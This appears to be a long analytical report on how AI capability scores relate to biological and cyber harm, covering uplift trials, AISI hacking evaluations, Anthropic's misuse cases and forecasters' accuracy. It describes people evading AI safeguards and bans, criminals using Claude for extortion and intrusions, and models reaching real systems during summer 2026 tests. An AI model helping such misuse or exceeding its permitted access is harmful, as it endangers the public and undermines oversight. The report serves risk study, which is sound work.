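*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, by Aidan Peppin and colleagues, argues that the evidence available in 2024 did not support the popular concern about AI and biological risk. An attacker must want to cause harm and have a plan, equipment, materials, laboratory skill, and a way to release the pathogen. Language models mainly helped with the early steps of gathering information and planning. Peppin and colleagues knew of no study linking better access to information with success at the later steps.

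The early studies also gave little sign that models helped even with planning. In one, students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, and the researchers concluded that AI would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible. But the study had no comparison group using only the internet. RAND included one in a study of 45 people, and those with AI did not produce significantly better plans. OpenAI found no significant benefit from GPT-4 in a study of 100 people.

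These small, early studies are weak evidence about today's models, and the UK AI Security Institute has since found that AI helps non-experts a great deal with planning. But the sceptics' argument about the later stages is better supported, given the Active Site result.

Righetti's model is one way to study the whole chain, as Peppin and colleagues recommended. It suggests that the need for equipment and materials reduces the risk but does not necessarily cancel AI's effect. Righetti reports estimates that the equipment costs $10,000 to $100,000, and he excludes people who could not afford it. Many of the experts he interviewed thought the practical obstacles were much easier to overcome than the laboratory work.

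The experts in the 2025 survey rated an attacker's chances lower. The median expert thought only 10% of science graduates could obtain the necessary genetic material, even without mandatory screening of orders. If 10% of capable people without biology PhDs could overcome the practical obstacles, instead of 26%, AI would raise the yearly risk from 0.13% to 0.58%. This is more than a fourfold increase, though the resulting risk is about half Righetti's figure with AI. AI's help would be nearly irrelevant only if the obstacles stopped almost everyone, which stronger screening might achieve.

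The argument from intent is harder to answer. Many terrorists want attention for a cause more than the highest possible death toll, and bombs and guns are easier to use. A contagious disease could also kill an attacker's own supporters, and al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread. COVID-19 does not seem to have made either group more interested in biological weapons. Righetti notes that no terrorist is known to have successfully used a contagious pathogen, and that biological attacks by terrorists killed nine people between 1970 and 2019.

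Those who are concerned reply that people who act alone have fewer supporters they would want to spare, and that a few extreme ideologies welcome mass death. They add that biological attacks may be rare because they are difficult, in which case the historical record would be a poor guide to a world where AI had made them easier. That is plausible, but attacks with bombs and guns would still be easier. The sceptics therefore have good reason to think that the risk is low, but less reason to think that AI cannot multiply it.

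### What recorded attempts add

Until 2026, the public evidence of misuse came mostly from research and from attacks that did not involve AI. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude models for work that could support biological weapons. The company believed no AI developer had published such evidence before.

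| Research | What Claude did |
|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity | Safeguards blocked the funding application; Claude later helped edit research documents |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Older, weaker models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design |
| How relatives of the smallpox virus evade immunity | Opus 5 drafted a complete funding application in about an hour |
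| Animal venoms as sources of painkillers and other drugs | Helped build a catalogue and a system for designing new molecules |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the research and with progress reports |

All five projects could have had legitimate purposes. The bird flu research might help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, and the venom project aimed to develop medicines. But Anthropic was worried by the combination of risky research, efforts to get around its restrictions and, in several cases, links to the state. The chikungunya work, for example, was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

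Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, admitted the company did not know whether that research was meant for a weapon. Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. That goes further than the published evidence. Scientists with peaceful aims also want help with funding applications, so the five cases might look much the same whether or not anyone was planning a weapon.

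The cases are weak evidence for or against Righetti's estimate. The people involved were trained scientists working within institutions, not novices acting alone, and two of the projects concerned toxins, which cannot cause an epidemic. But Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and new, so there could be lone novices even though none appear among them.

*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports on a survey of over 100 national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology. Of these, 70% thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They thought the main danger was that AI would make this easier for less-skilled people and states. The five cases point to different people, for whom the sceptics' argument about equipment and materials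 is weaker. The bird flu researcher's group probably had physical samples of the virus, and the smallpox-related application described access to high-security laboratories.

The cases also show that such scientists want the best American models enough to evade restrictions. Bans were only partly effective, because the operator of the service behind the chikungunya request regained access within days. Safeguards limited the help in the bird flu case, where the researcher had to rely on weaker models. They did little in the venom and toxin cases, because Anthropic had designed them mainly to keep novices from making known weapons.

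The biggest gap for a forecaster is the lack of data on how common such misuse is. A search of 30 days of activity linked to what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic does not say how many dangerous projects it would expect to miss, or how much Claude helped any of the scientists progress. It also sees only what people do with its own models, so its records would not include anyone who ran an open-weight model on their own computers.

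## What cyber misuse shows about capability scores and harm

If higher test scores lead to more harm, the effect should appear first in hacking. Evaluators have scored AI models' hacking skills for years, attacks happen every day, and governments and companies count at least some of them. Models are scored in a similar way on biology, but there are almost no biological attacks to compare those scores with.

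### How quickly the scores rose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked these skills since 2023. Its simpler tests are self-contained puzzles in which a model must find and use a weakness in a computer system. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models of spring 2024 could barely complete beginner puzzles, and no model could complete an expert puzzle before April 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the expert puzzles in 73% of its attempts.

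Real attacks chain many steps together, so AISI also builds simulated company networks. The first, called The Last Ones, is small and weakly defended. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had finished in six of ten attempts and had also completed AISI's only other network.

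AISI therefore built Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no weakness deliberately left for a model to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to build and that AISI's chief executive had expected it to hold for much longer.

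GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. These samples are small, and a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. A pass-or-fail milestone would also leave out a large difference in cost between the two models. The median run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which would matter to a criminal who wanted to attack many companies.

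AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category. Both did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to how difficult the challenges are for AI, and a milestone based on them could be misleading.

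### What the records of misuse contain

In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. The NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024) reported that criminals were already using AI to do both. The forecast would still have been hard to score, because a scorer would have had to estimate how many attacks would have happened without AI.

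AI companies published more specific cases in 2025. Anthropic's August threat intelligence report described a criminal who had used Claude to extort at least 17 organisations, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. In November the company reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 targets and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work. OpenAI's October report, however, concluded that attackers were using AI to speed up old methods and were not gaining new abilities from its models.

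These cases came before the milestones. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, after both campaigns had begun. AISI estimates that this model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, though the test was restricted and understates what models can do. The attackers managed with earlier models because they could direct the AI and step in where it failed. A milestone that requires a model to complete an attack alone will therefore be reached too late to warn of misuse by people who are willing to help the model.

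Loss data go back further but do not isolate AI's effect. Internet crime losses reported to the FBI, most of them from fraud, rose from $12.5 billion in 2023 to $16.6 billion in 2024. Ransomware payments, which victims make to hackers who have locked or stolen their data, fell by about a third in 2024 to roughly $814 million, according to the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis. The NCSC dealt with 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, although no model could yet take over even AISI's small network. When totals change this much for other reasons, only a very large effect of AI would be noticeable.

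Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) reports another official count with the same problem, because it covers attacks with and without AI. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a joint warning about advanced AI. *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that AI had already made intrusions more efficient, which describes how attackers work but doesn't show how much damage they do.

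The clearest evidence of a change came that autumn. On September 22, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The position was much the same on November 3 (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

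| Period | Test results | Misuse and attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Models barely complete beginner puzzles | Criminals use AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks |
| 2025 | Models complete their first expert puzzles | Attackers use Claude against dozens of organisations |
| April to June 2026 | Models take over AISI's first two networks | Intelligence agencies report more efficient intrusions |
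| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra at least doubles its predecessor's success rates on real products | Record patching, but no comparable rise in attacks |
| November to December 2026 | Two models take over Zero Energy in every completed run | A "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks |

### Break-ins and outages that were not misuse

In summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems while evaluators were testing their hacking skills. No criminal was involved, so these incidents belong with the test results. They show that the skill works outside a simulation, which tests on AISI's simulated networks could not show. However, the models mostly got in by basic means, so the incidents may reflect weak security more than exceptional AI. They are no evidence of how many people want to use AI for crime. A count of "AI cyber incidents" that included them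 would rise whenever companies ran more tests.

Outages can also look like attacks. In November 2026, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency within a week. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that the failures were connected or caused by a cyberattack.

The Associated Press did find a possible indirect link to AI. Organisations are rushing to fix flaws that AI has found, and a rushed fix can break something. The US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the National Security Agency's outage. AI's hacking ability can therefore cause disruption without any attacker, and a forecasting question that counted only attacks would leave out such disruption.

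### How long the harm took to arrive

Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones in April 2026, and the NCSC dates the rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, about five months later. That delay matches AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking. The NCSC's explanation partly supports the idea that the harm began when open-weight models caught up. The NCSC attributes attackers' lower costs largely to the spread of software that lets AI models carry out attacks, together with cheap open models and illegally resold access to closed ones.

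But the timing may be a coincidence. The NCSC also found that attackers were exploiting only known weaknesses, and that their AI tools gave the typical attacker no new ability. Such attacks probably did not require a model as good as Mythos Preview. The strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, can't have caused a rise that began in September, because its weights came out only in November.

The decisive change may have been better software around models that were already good enough. If so, the relevant ability existed by the summer of 2025, when a criminal used Claude to extort 17 organisations, and the wider rise took more than a year to follow. The length of the delay therefore depends heavily on which test result a forecaster counts from.

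Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to launch an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites sceptics who point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to customers on April 23, 2026, and five months later there was still no visible surge in attacks.

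This is fairly good evidence that putting such a model on sale does not cause an immediate jump in harm. It is weaker evidence that the skill is harmless, because GPT-5.5 had safeguards and attackers need time to change how they work.

### Why the records are hard to read

AI-assisted attacks can increase without the total number of attacks increasing. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a month and use AI in 50 of them. If they later use AI in 200 but still attempt 1,000, AI-assisted attacks have quadrupled, but victims may be no worse off. This could explain why the NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks so soon after experts had reported no general rise in the exploitation of software flaws. Or that rise may have been too recent to show in the general figures.

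The recorded number of AI-assisted attacks also depends on how easily investigators can recognise them. The NCSC describes the current tools as noisy and therefore easy to detect. If attackers switch to stealthier ones, the count could fall while the harm grows. AI companies' threat reports also leave out attackers who run open-weight models themselves.

Capability scores are hard to translate into harm mainly because defenders use the same models as attackers. The British government found "hundreds of potential security issues" when it tried AI on its own networks, and by November the Linux kernel project was fixing more than a thousand flaws in a month. If AI doubled the number of attempted attacks and AI-assisted patching halved the share that worked, the number of successful attacks would not change. Someone who looked only at that total would wrongly conclude that AI had made no difference.

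Officials disagree somewhat about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. In September the NCSC's Dave Chismon argued that it helps attackers more for now, because they can tell at once whether an attack has worked, whereas defenders often get no clear sign of success and may shut down their own company by mistake. In its annual report in November, the agency nevertheless expected defenders to keep a structural advantage because they own the systems and can change them. Both views could be right, since defenders need time and money to use that advantage.

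### Asking experts what a score is worth

Researchers have asked experts to estimate how much a given score adds to the risk, because incident records don't show this. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) splits a criminal attack on a large company into six parts, from the number of criminal groups to the damage per attack. The paper studies one part, the chance that a group successfully creates and deploys malware. Forecasters in another study had estimated this chance at 25% without AI.

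The experts considered five puzzles from Cybench, a hacking benchmark. The fastest human team had taken seven minutes to solve the easiest and five and a half hours to solve the hardest. For each puzzle, they estimated the group's chance of success if its AI model could solve that puzzle but nothing harder. They thought the models of the time raised the chance from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the whole benchmark would raise it to 40–65%. If nothing else about the attack changed, going from 25% to 40–65% would multiply the expected damage by 1.6 to 2.6.

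These estimates come from only five experts. Seven completed the two-hour workshop, but the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question. The other five had worked in two groups that reached different conclusions. For the fourth puzzle, the three experts in one group gave final estimates of 55% to 60%, while both experts in the other gave 33%. The first group therefore expected about four times as much benefit from the same test result.

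Their disagreement resembles the one about the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from a model that has it. The second thought that real attacks are much messier than puzzles and that few people know how to use a model well. Murray and colleagues concluded that more puzzles would not settle this, and that uplift studies would do more to show what a test result means in practice.

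Models have since gone well beyond the hardest puzzle in the workshop. By May 2026 Mythos Preview was solving the six longest tasks in AISI's puzzle collection every time. AISI estimates that each would take an expert at least eight hours. The experts' estimate of 40% to 65% should therefore apply to a criminal group with unrestricted access to such a model. But nobody can check this estimate against the records, because failed attacks often leave no trace and the number of attempts is unknown.

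*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to a whole attack. For attacks with and without AI, experts, or AI models standing in for them, estimate the number of attackers, how often each tries, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage. Simulations then combine these estimates into a forecast of yearly losses. Luca Righetti's model of biological attacks has almost the same structure.

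Such a forecast is useful partly because recorded losses can show that it is wrong. If it predicts ten times the usual damage and losses barely change, its makers know they have to review it. Murray and colleagues concede that there is still little data on harm directly linked to AI. They consider biological weapons a partial exception, because the lack of attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk.

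That bound is not very useful for judging AI's effect. Righetti's estimates imply about 0.8 attacks per century with today's risk and 5.6 if AI gave many more people the necessary skill. A forecaster who initially found the two rates equally credible would need about 48 years without an attack to favour the lower one by ten to one.

### What carries over to biology

Taking over a simulated network is close to the harmful act itself, while a virology test measures only one of the things an attacker needs. AI also gave Active Site's novices no clear advantage in the laboratory. If test scores are only loosely connected to harm in hacking, it seems reasonable to expect an even looser connection in biology.

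This reasoning has a weakness, however, because the same amount of help from AI may matter more in biology. Criminals could already get hacking tools and expertise, so AI has mostly helped existing attackers work faster and more cheaply. Few people can make a virus, and most of the increase in Righetti's model comes from people who could not make one before.

How much harm a score implies also depends on how many attempts a person can make. Suppose an attempt has a 5% chance of success in either field. A hacker who lets software try 100 times has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, while someone who can fit four attempts into a year of laboratory work has about a 19% chance. A model that usually fails can therefore be quite dangerous in hacking and still be of limited use to a biologist. Learning from failed attempts is also harder in biology, because an experiment can take weeks and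 end in an ambiguous result. Laboratories run by AI agents could eventually narrow the difference by making attempts faster and cheaper.

There are many criminal hackers, and most of them want money. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. Releasing a contagious virus is a poor way to make money, and very few people want to do it.

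The hacking evidence gives little support to Righetti's assumption that AI would also make people more willing to attack. It doesn't refute the assumption either, because attack records don't show how many people wanted to attack but gave up for lack of skill.

AI companies have treated hacking and biological risk in similar ways. In August 2026 OpenAI said its approach to hacking followed the principle it had used for biology in June 2025, when it strengthened safeguards and expanded testing. It also wants defenders to use its models to find software flaws before attackers do. That works less well against biological viruses, which take far longer to counter. But a biological attacker may have to order DNA from a company that can refuse, a checkpoint that hacking lacks.

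The biggest difference is that a late warning could mean far more harm in biology than in hacking. When AI-assisted hacking began to rise, the NCSC could study the early cases and tell organisations how to prevent nearly all of them. In biology, the first clear case might be an epidemic that kills millions of people. A quiet period after a virology milestone is also much less reassuring than one after a hacking milestone. Hacking had several quiet months in 2026 even though it had many willing attackers. Very few people try to cause an epidemic, so years without an attack would be likely even if AI had multiplied the risk by seven.

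## Why the 2025 forecasts were overtaken, and what followed

The Forecasting Research Institute finished polling for its survey in February 2025. The median respondent did not expect an AI model to outperform the best of five teams of virologists until after 2030. When the institute published the survey in July, it reported that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team.

| Date | What happened |
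|---|---|
| February 2024 | Google releases Gemini 1.5 Pro, which SecureBio later finds to be better than the median virologist |
| October 2024 | Anthropic releases a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that scores 33.6% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) |
| December 2024 to February 2025 | The institute polls experts and superforecasters |
| April 2025 | OpenAI releases o3, which scores 43.8%, and SecureBio publishes the test |
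| July 2025 | The institute publishes the survey |
| August 2025 | Active Site's laboratory trial ends, and the institute agrees to survey forecasters about it |

The experts had given their 1.5% estimate for a hypothetical future, and nobody had yet asked them again after part of it came true. TIME's headline nevertheless said experts were predicting that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely.

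The Forecasting Research Institute thinks models had probably also met another of its milestones, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats. Its summary doesn't define "strong" or name a model, so this is weaker evidence than the VCT result. The claim is still plausible, because OpenAI reported in August 2025 that a modified copy of its open-weight model gpt-oss had outscored experts on questions of this kind.

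Both milestones are written tests. There is no sign that AI has reached the survey's laboratory milestones, such as enabling half of non-experts to make influenza virus, so the experts' dates for those, 2030 to 2040, may still be right.

### Where the models already stood

When forecasters underestimate the pace of progress, their errors usually start small and grow. This forecast failed within about two months, so the respondents were probably mistaken about what AI could already do. OpenAI had announced o3's scores in programming and mathematics by the end of 2024, so some version of the model existed while the institute was still polling.

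Few people had the information to forecast better, because SecureBio had not published any VCT scores, and TIME reports that the respondents didn't know it was testing models for this ability. Even SecureBio was surprised that models had begun to beat virologists a year earlier. It asked some of the participating virologists whether a model as good as they were would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, yet none of them used language models at work. People who don't use the models are unlikely to notice how much the models have improved.

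Even with SecureBio's data, a respondent in January 2025 would not have thought the milestone had already been reached, because the best team is much harder to beat than the median virologist. But they would have known that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%. Six months later, o3 scored about ten points higher. The respondent would have needed a reason to expect that gain to take years.

Another survey from the same winter, analysed by Epoch AI, suggests how much knowing the current score helps forecasters. It gave them the latest score on each of five benchmarks, and their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close. The median forecast for a test of machine learning research was 1.1, and the result was 1.13. The median forecast was 20 points too low on a hacking benchmark and seven points too high on a programming one.

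These forecasters may also have done well because they knew more about AI than the biologists did. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every job by 2030, but enthusiasm about AI probably doesn't explain their accuracy, because those who expected such machines later were about as accurate as those who expected them sooner. The forecasters also had to look only one year ahead, which is easier than predicting the year in which a model will pass a threshold.

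### How often forecasters expect too little from AI

The Forecasting Research Institute had seen forecasters underestimate AI before. In 2022 it brought together 169 experts and superforecasters for a tournament on threats to humanity, and 38 of the 172 questions had been settled by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to AI achievements that later occurred.

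| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Anyone who underestimated language models in general would have been wrong about all four results, so they don't count as four independent mistakes. The underestimation has nevertheless continued. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

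Todd's own forecasts show that knowing the current score is not always enough to predict progress accurately. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% in September 2026. In December 2024, the month the virology polling began, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

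Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether this would last, so he often picked a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise. The same amount of progress that takes a model from 2% to 4% may later take it from 10% to 20%, but he had expected something more like 12%.

The uncertainty about the trend was reasonable, and the experts answering the virology survey faced it too. Many would probably have given dates that were too late even if they had known all the scores. But the scores they didn't know explain why they were wrong so soon, which a general tendency to underestimate AI does not.

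Forecasters can also overestimate progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over its own development within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure later revised to 75%. Todd still counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts. Moving every forecast date five years earlier would therefore be a crude correction. In the 2022 tournament, most individuals did worse than a simple formula that continued the current trend. Nobody could have used that formula for the VCT in January 2025, because no trend had been published.

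### What the respondents may have pictured

The experts may also have imagined something harder than the test. "Matching the top team of virologists" suggests a model that could run a good laboratory's weekly meeting, whereas o3 correctly answered 44% of the questions on a strictly marked written test. SecureBio had expected individual virologists to score higher than 22%, and the survey's respondents probably had too. If they pictured a team scoring 80% or 90%, a date after 2030 would have seemed sensible.

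The experts' other answers fit this explanation, since they gave several quite different milestones the same 1.5% risk and expected most of them in the same decade. They may have been picturing a single event, AI becoming as good as a virologist. The respondents' written reasons might confirm this, if they described what a passing model could do.

The wording of the date question explains much less. It asked when AI would outperform the best team, and o3 may only have tied it. Some respondents may also have given the year they expected someone to run the comparison, since few people pay teams of virologists to take tests. Allowing for either would move the date by months or perhaps a year or two. Under almost any reading of the question, the milestone arrived years before 2030. By April 2026, SecureBio had measured GPT-5.5 at 52.0%, about eight points above o3, and had found a model that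 beat every individual virologist.

An early result also doesn't prove that each forecast was unreasonable. A person whose median date was 2031 could have given a 15% chance to 2025 or 2026, and events with a 15% chance do happen. But the median respondent's forecasts were too late on so many other AI questions that bad luck is not a good explanation for the group's error.

The missing scores were probably the main cause of the forecasting error. Misunderstanding of the test and the usual underestimate of AI progress probably made it worse. This is fairly encouraging for survey designers, because scores and sample questions are easy to provide.

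### The opposite mistake in the laboratory

Forecasters overestimated what people would achieve with AI. Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters what share of novices in Active Site's trial would complete the three core laboratory tasks. The median forecast for the group with AI models was 27%, but 5.2% of that group succeeded.

| Who made the forecast | Internet only | With AI models | Ratio |
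|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| The trial's designers | 19% | 40% | 2.1 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The 30 biosecurity experts ranked between the superforecasters and the virologists. This order is uncertain because the groups are small. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled their respondents, this order held in just over three quarters of the samples. None of the differences they tested between groups was statistically significant.

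The virologists made a different kind of mistake from the others. They greatly overestimated novices' success rate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but they expected AI to improve it by only a third, very close to the 1.32-fold increase that Hong and colleagues later estimated for the core tasks by combining the trial's results. The superforecasters were nearly right about novices without AI and expected AI to double their success. These expected improvements are rough measures because each is a ratio of two medians, which no single forecaster need have expected. Even so, the table is not evidence that virologists understood AI's effect least.

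The trial is also stronger evidence against the forecast success rates than against the forecast ratios. Only four of the 77 people succeeded, which makes a true rate of 27% almost impossible and even the superforecasters' 16% very unlikely. But the trial was too small to rule out a doubling from a low starting rate.

Hong and colleagues note that forecasters also tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science studies. Similarly, between the second and eighth weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it did. The group without AI may have been imagining a better assistant than the one the others used.

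Superforecasters were the most accurate group on the laboratory trial and the least accurate on the AI results in the 2022 tournament. In that tournament they also came closer than the experts on two climate technologies, both of which advanced more slowly than expected. They forecast that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year by 2024. The experts forecast 0.60 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. In all these cases the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did. That tendency makes their forecasts more accurate when a technology has to work in the physical world and less accurate when a computer program is improving quickly, so their success on the trial may not show any special insight into AI and biology.

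Epoch AI blurs the difference between the two kinds of question. Its forecasters gave only a 30% chance to a higher biological risk rating from OpenAI. To explain why, Epoch AI cites a 2025 study, presumably the virology survey, as showing that experts drastically underestimated uplift. But those experts underestimated a model's test score. When Active Site measured uplift in a laboratory, it was lower than forecasters had predicted.

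### What they expect from the next trial

After seeing the result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models and 11% if it did so in 2030. Half of them gave figures between 6% and 7.5% for 2026 and between 8% and 15% for 2030.

These forecasts may be too low. Across both groups in the first trial, nine of 153 people (5.9%) succeeded, so a forecast of 7% implies very little help from the models of 2026. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that those models no longer make several of the mistakes that had misled participants. The forecasters may have replaced an estimate that was much too high with one too close to a single noisy result. The virology survey shows how badly a forecast for 2030 can go wrong when it is based on outdated knowledge of what models can do.

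A repeat of the same size could not settle the matter, because if the true success rate were 7%, a group of 77 people could easily produce a result anywhere from about 1% to 13% by chance. A result of 11% in 2026 would therefore not prove that the forecasters had been four years too slow.

### Why the risk estimate did not rise

The 77 forecasters' median forecast of an epidemic for 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the first panel's figure before the milestone. If forecasters had all followed the first panel's estimates, their forecasts would have risen towards 1.5% after April 2025. The 77 answered after SecureBio had published o3's score and the institute had announced that o3 matched the top team, since Active Site approached the institute about its trial that August. Three months after giving that forecast, once they had seen the trial's result, they lowered their median to 0.2%.

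These were mostly or entirely different people, and the first panel was an unusual group. *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the institute invited about 1,500 experts and only 46 completed the survey. They had been told to expect five to 15 hours of work. People willing to spend that long on a survey about AI and epidemics may well be more worried than their colleagues. The post concludes that the results should not change anyone's mind much.

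But a more worried panel should also have given a higher figure before the milestone, and both panels said 0.3%. Chance can't explain the difference either. Only about a quarter of the later forecasters put the risk at 1% or more. If half of all such forecasters believed it was at least 1.5%, a random sample of 77 would almost never include so few who put it at 1% or more.

The wording makes the puzzle slightly worse, because the later survey also counted outbreaks that do $1 trillion in damage, and a broader event should get a higher probability. A question on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* page suggests that wording can matter. In late 2025 the initiative's forecasters gave a 7% chance that human bioengineering would cause a major biological event before 2030, or about 1.8% a year. That is six times the institute's figure, but the question also covers animal and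 plant diseases, and different people answered it. Because of these differences, the 1.8% doesn't confirm the 1.5%, even though the two are close.

Trust in safeguards could explain part of the difference, since AI companies strengthened their protections against biological misuse in 2025. But the first panel's forecast of 0.4% with safeguards also depended on closed frontier models and mandatory screening of DNA orders, and capable open-weight models appeared in 2025. A forecaster would have needed a great deal of trust in voluntary measures to expect them to cancel the whole increase.

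The best explanation is that the milestone came to seem less important. The two panels gave similar risk estimates for laboratory success. The first put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and the second put it at 1.3% if half the participants in a repeat of Active Site's trial completed the core tasks. The tasks differ, and opinions were so widely spread that the close match is partly luck. But both panels thought the risk would be about four times as high if AI made half of novices competent in a laboratory. They differed over a written test, which only one panel could read about while the other had to imagine it.

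When people imagine a milestone, they leave out the complicating details. Someone picturing a model as good as the best virologists doesn't also picture a 44% score, a possible tie, or a model that has been on sale for months with no obvious consequences. Another pair of answers from the second panel shows a similar effect. Before the trial's result came out, the panel expected 27% of novices with AI to succeed and put the risk at 0.3%. Yet when Parry and colleagues asked them to assume that a repeat trial had found 25%, they put the risk at 0.7%. Part of the difference is reasonable, because only 5% succeeded without AI in the imagined trial, so more of the success was due to AI. The rest may arise because stating an assumption explicitly focuses people's attention on it.

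Some members of the second panel may not have heard about o3's result, or may not have connected it with the question. Others may have raised their estimates well before the survey because of AI's general progress, and would otherwise have said 0.1%. A single median can't distinguish these people from those who thought the test unimportant.

Forecasters still link AI's abilities to catastrophe in general. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. The rapid scenario, though, is also hypothetical, and it describes AI that matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks, which is a far more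 dramatic advance than a good score on a virology test.

### Reassessment and moving the goalposts

An expert who has lowered a forecast from 1.5% in January 2025 to 0.3% now may have learned something or may just be making excuses. The two can look identical from outside, but the reasons for the change usually differ.

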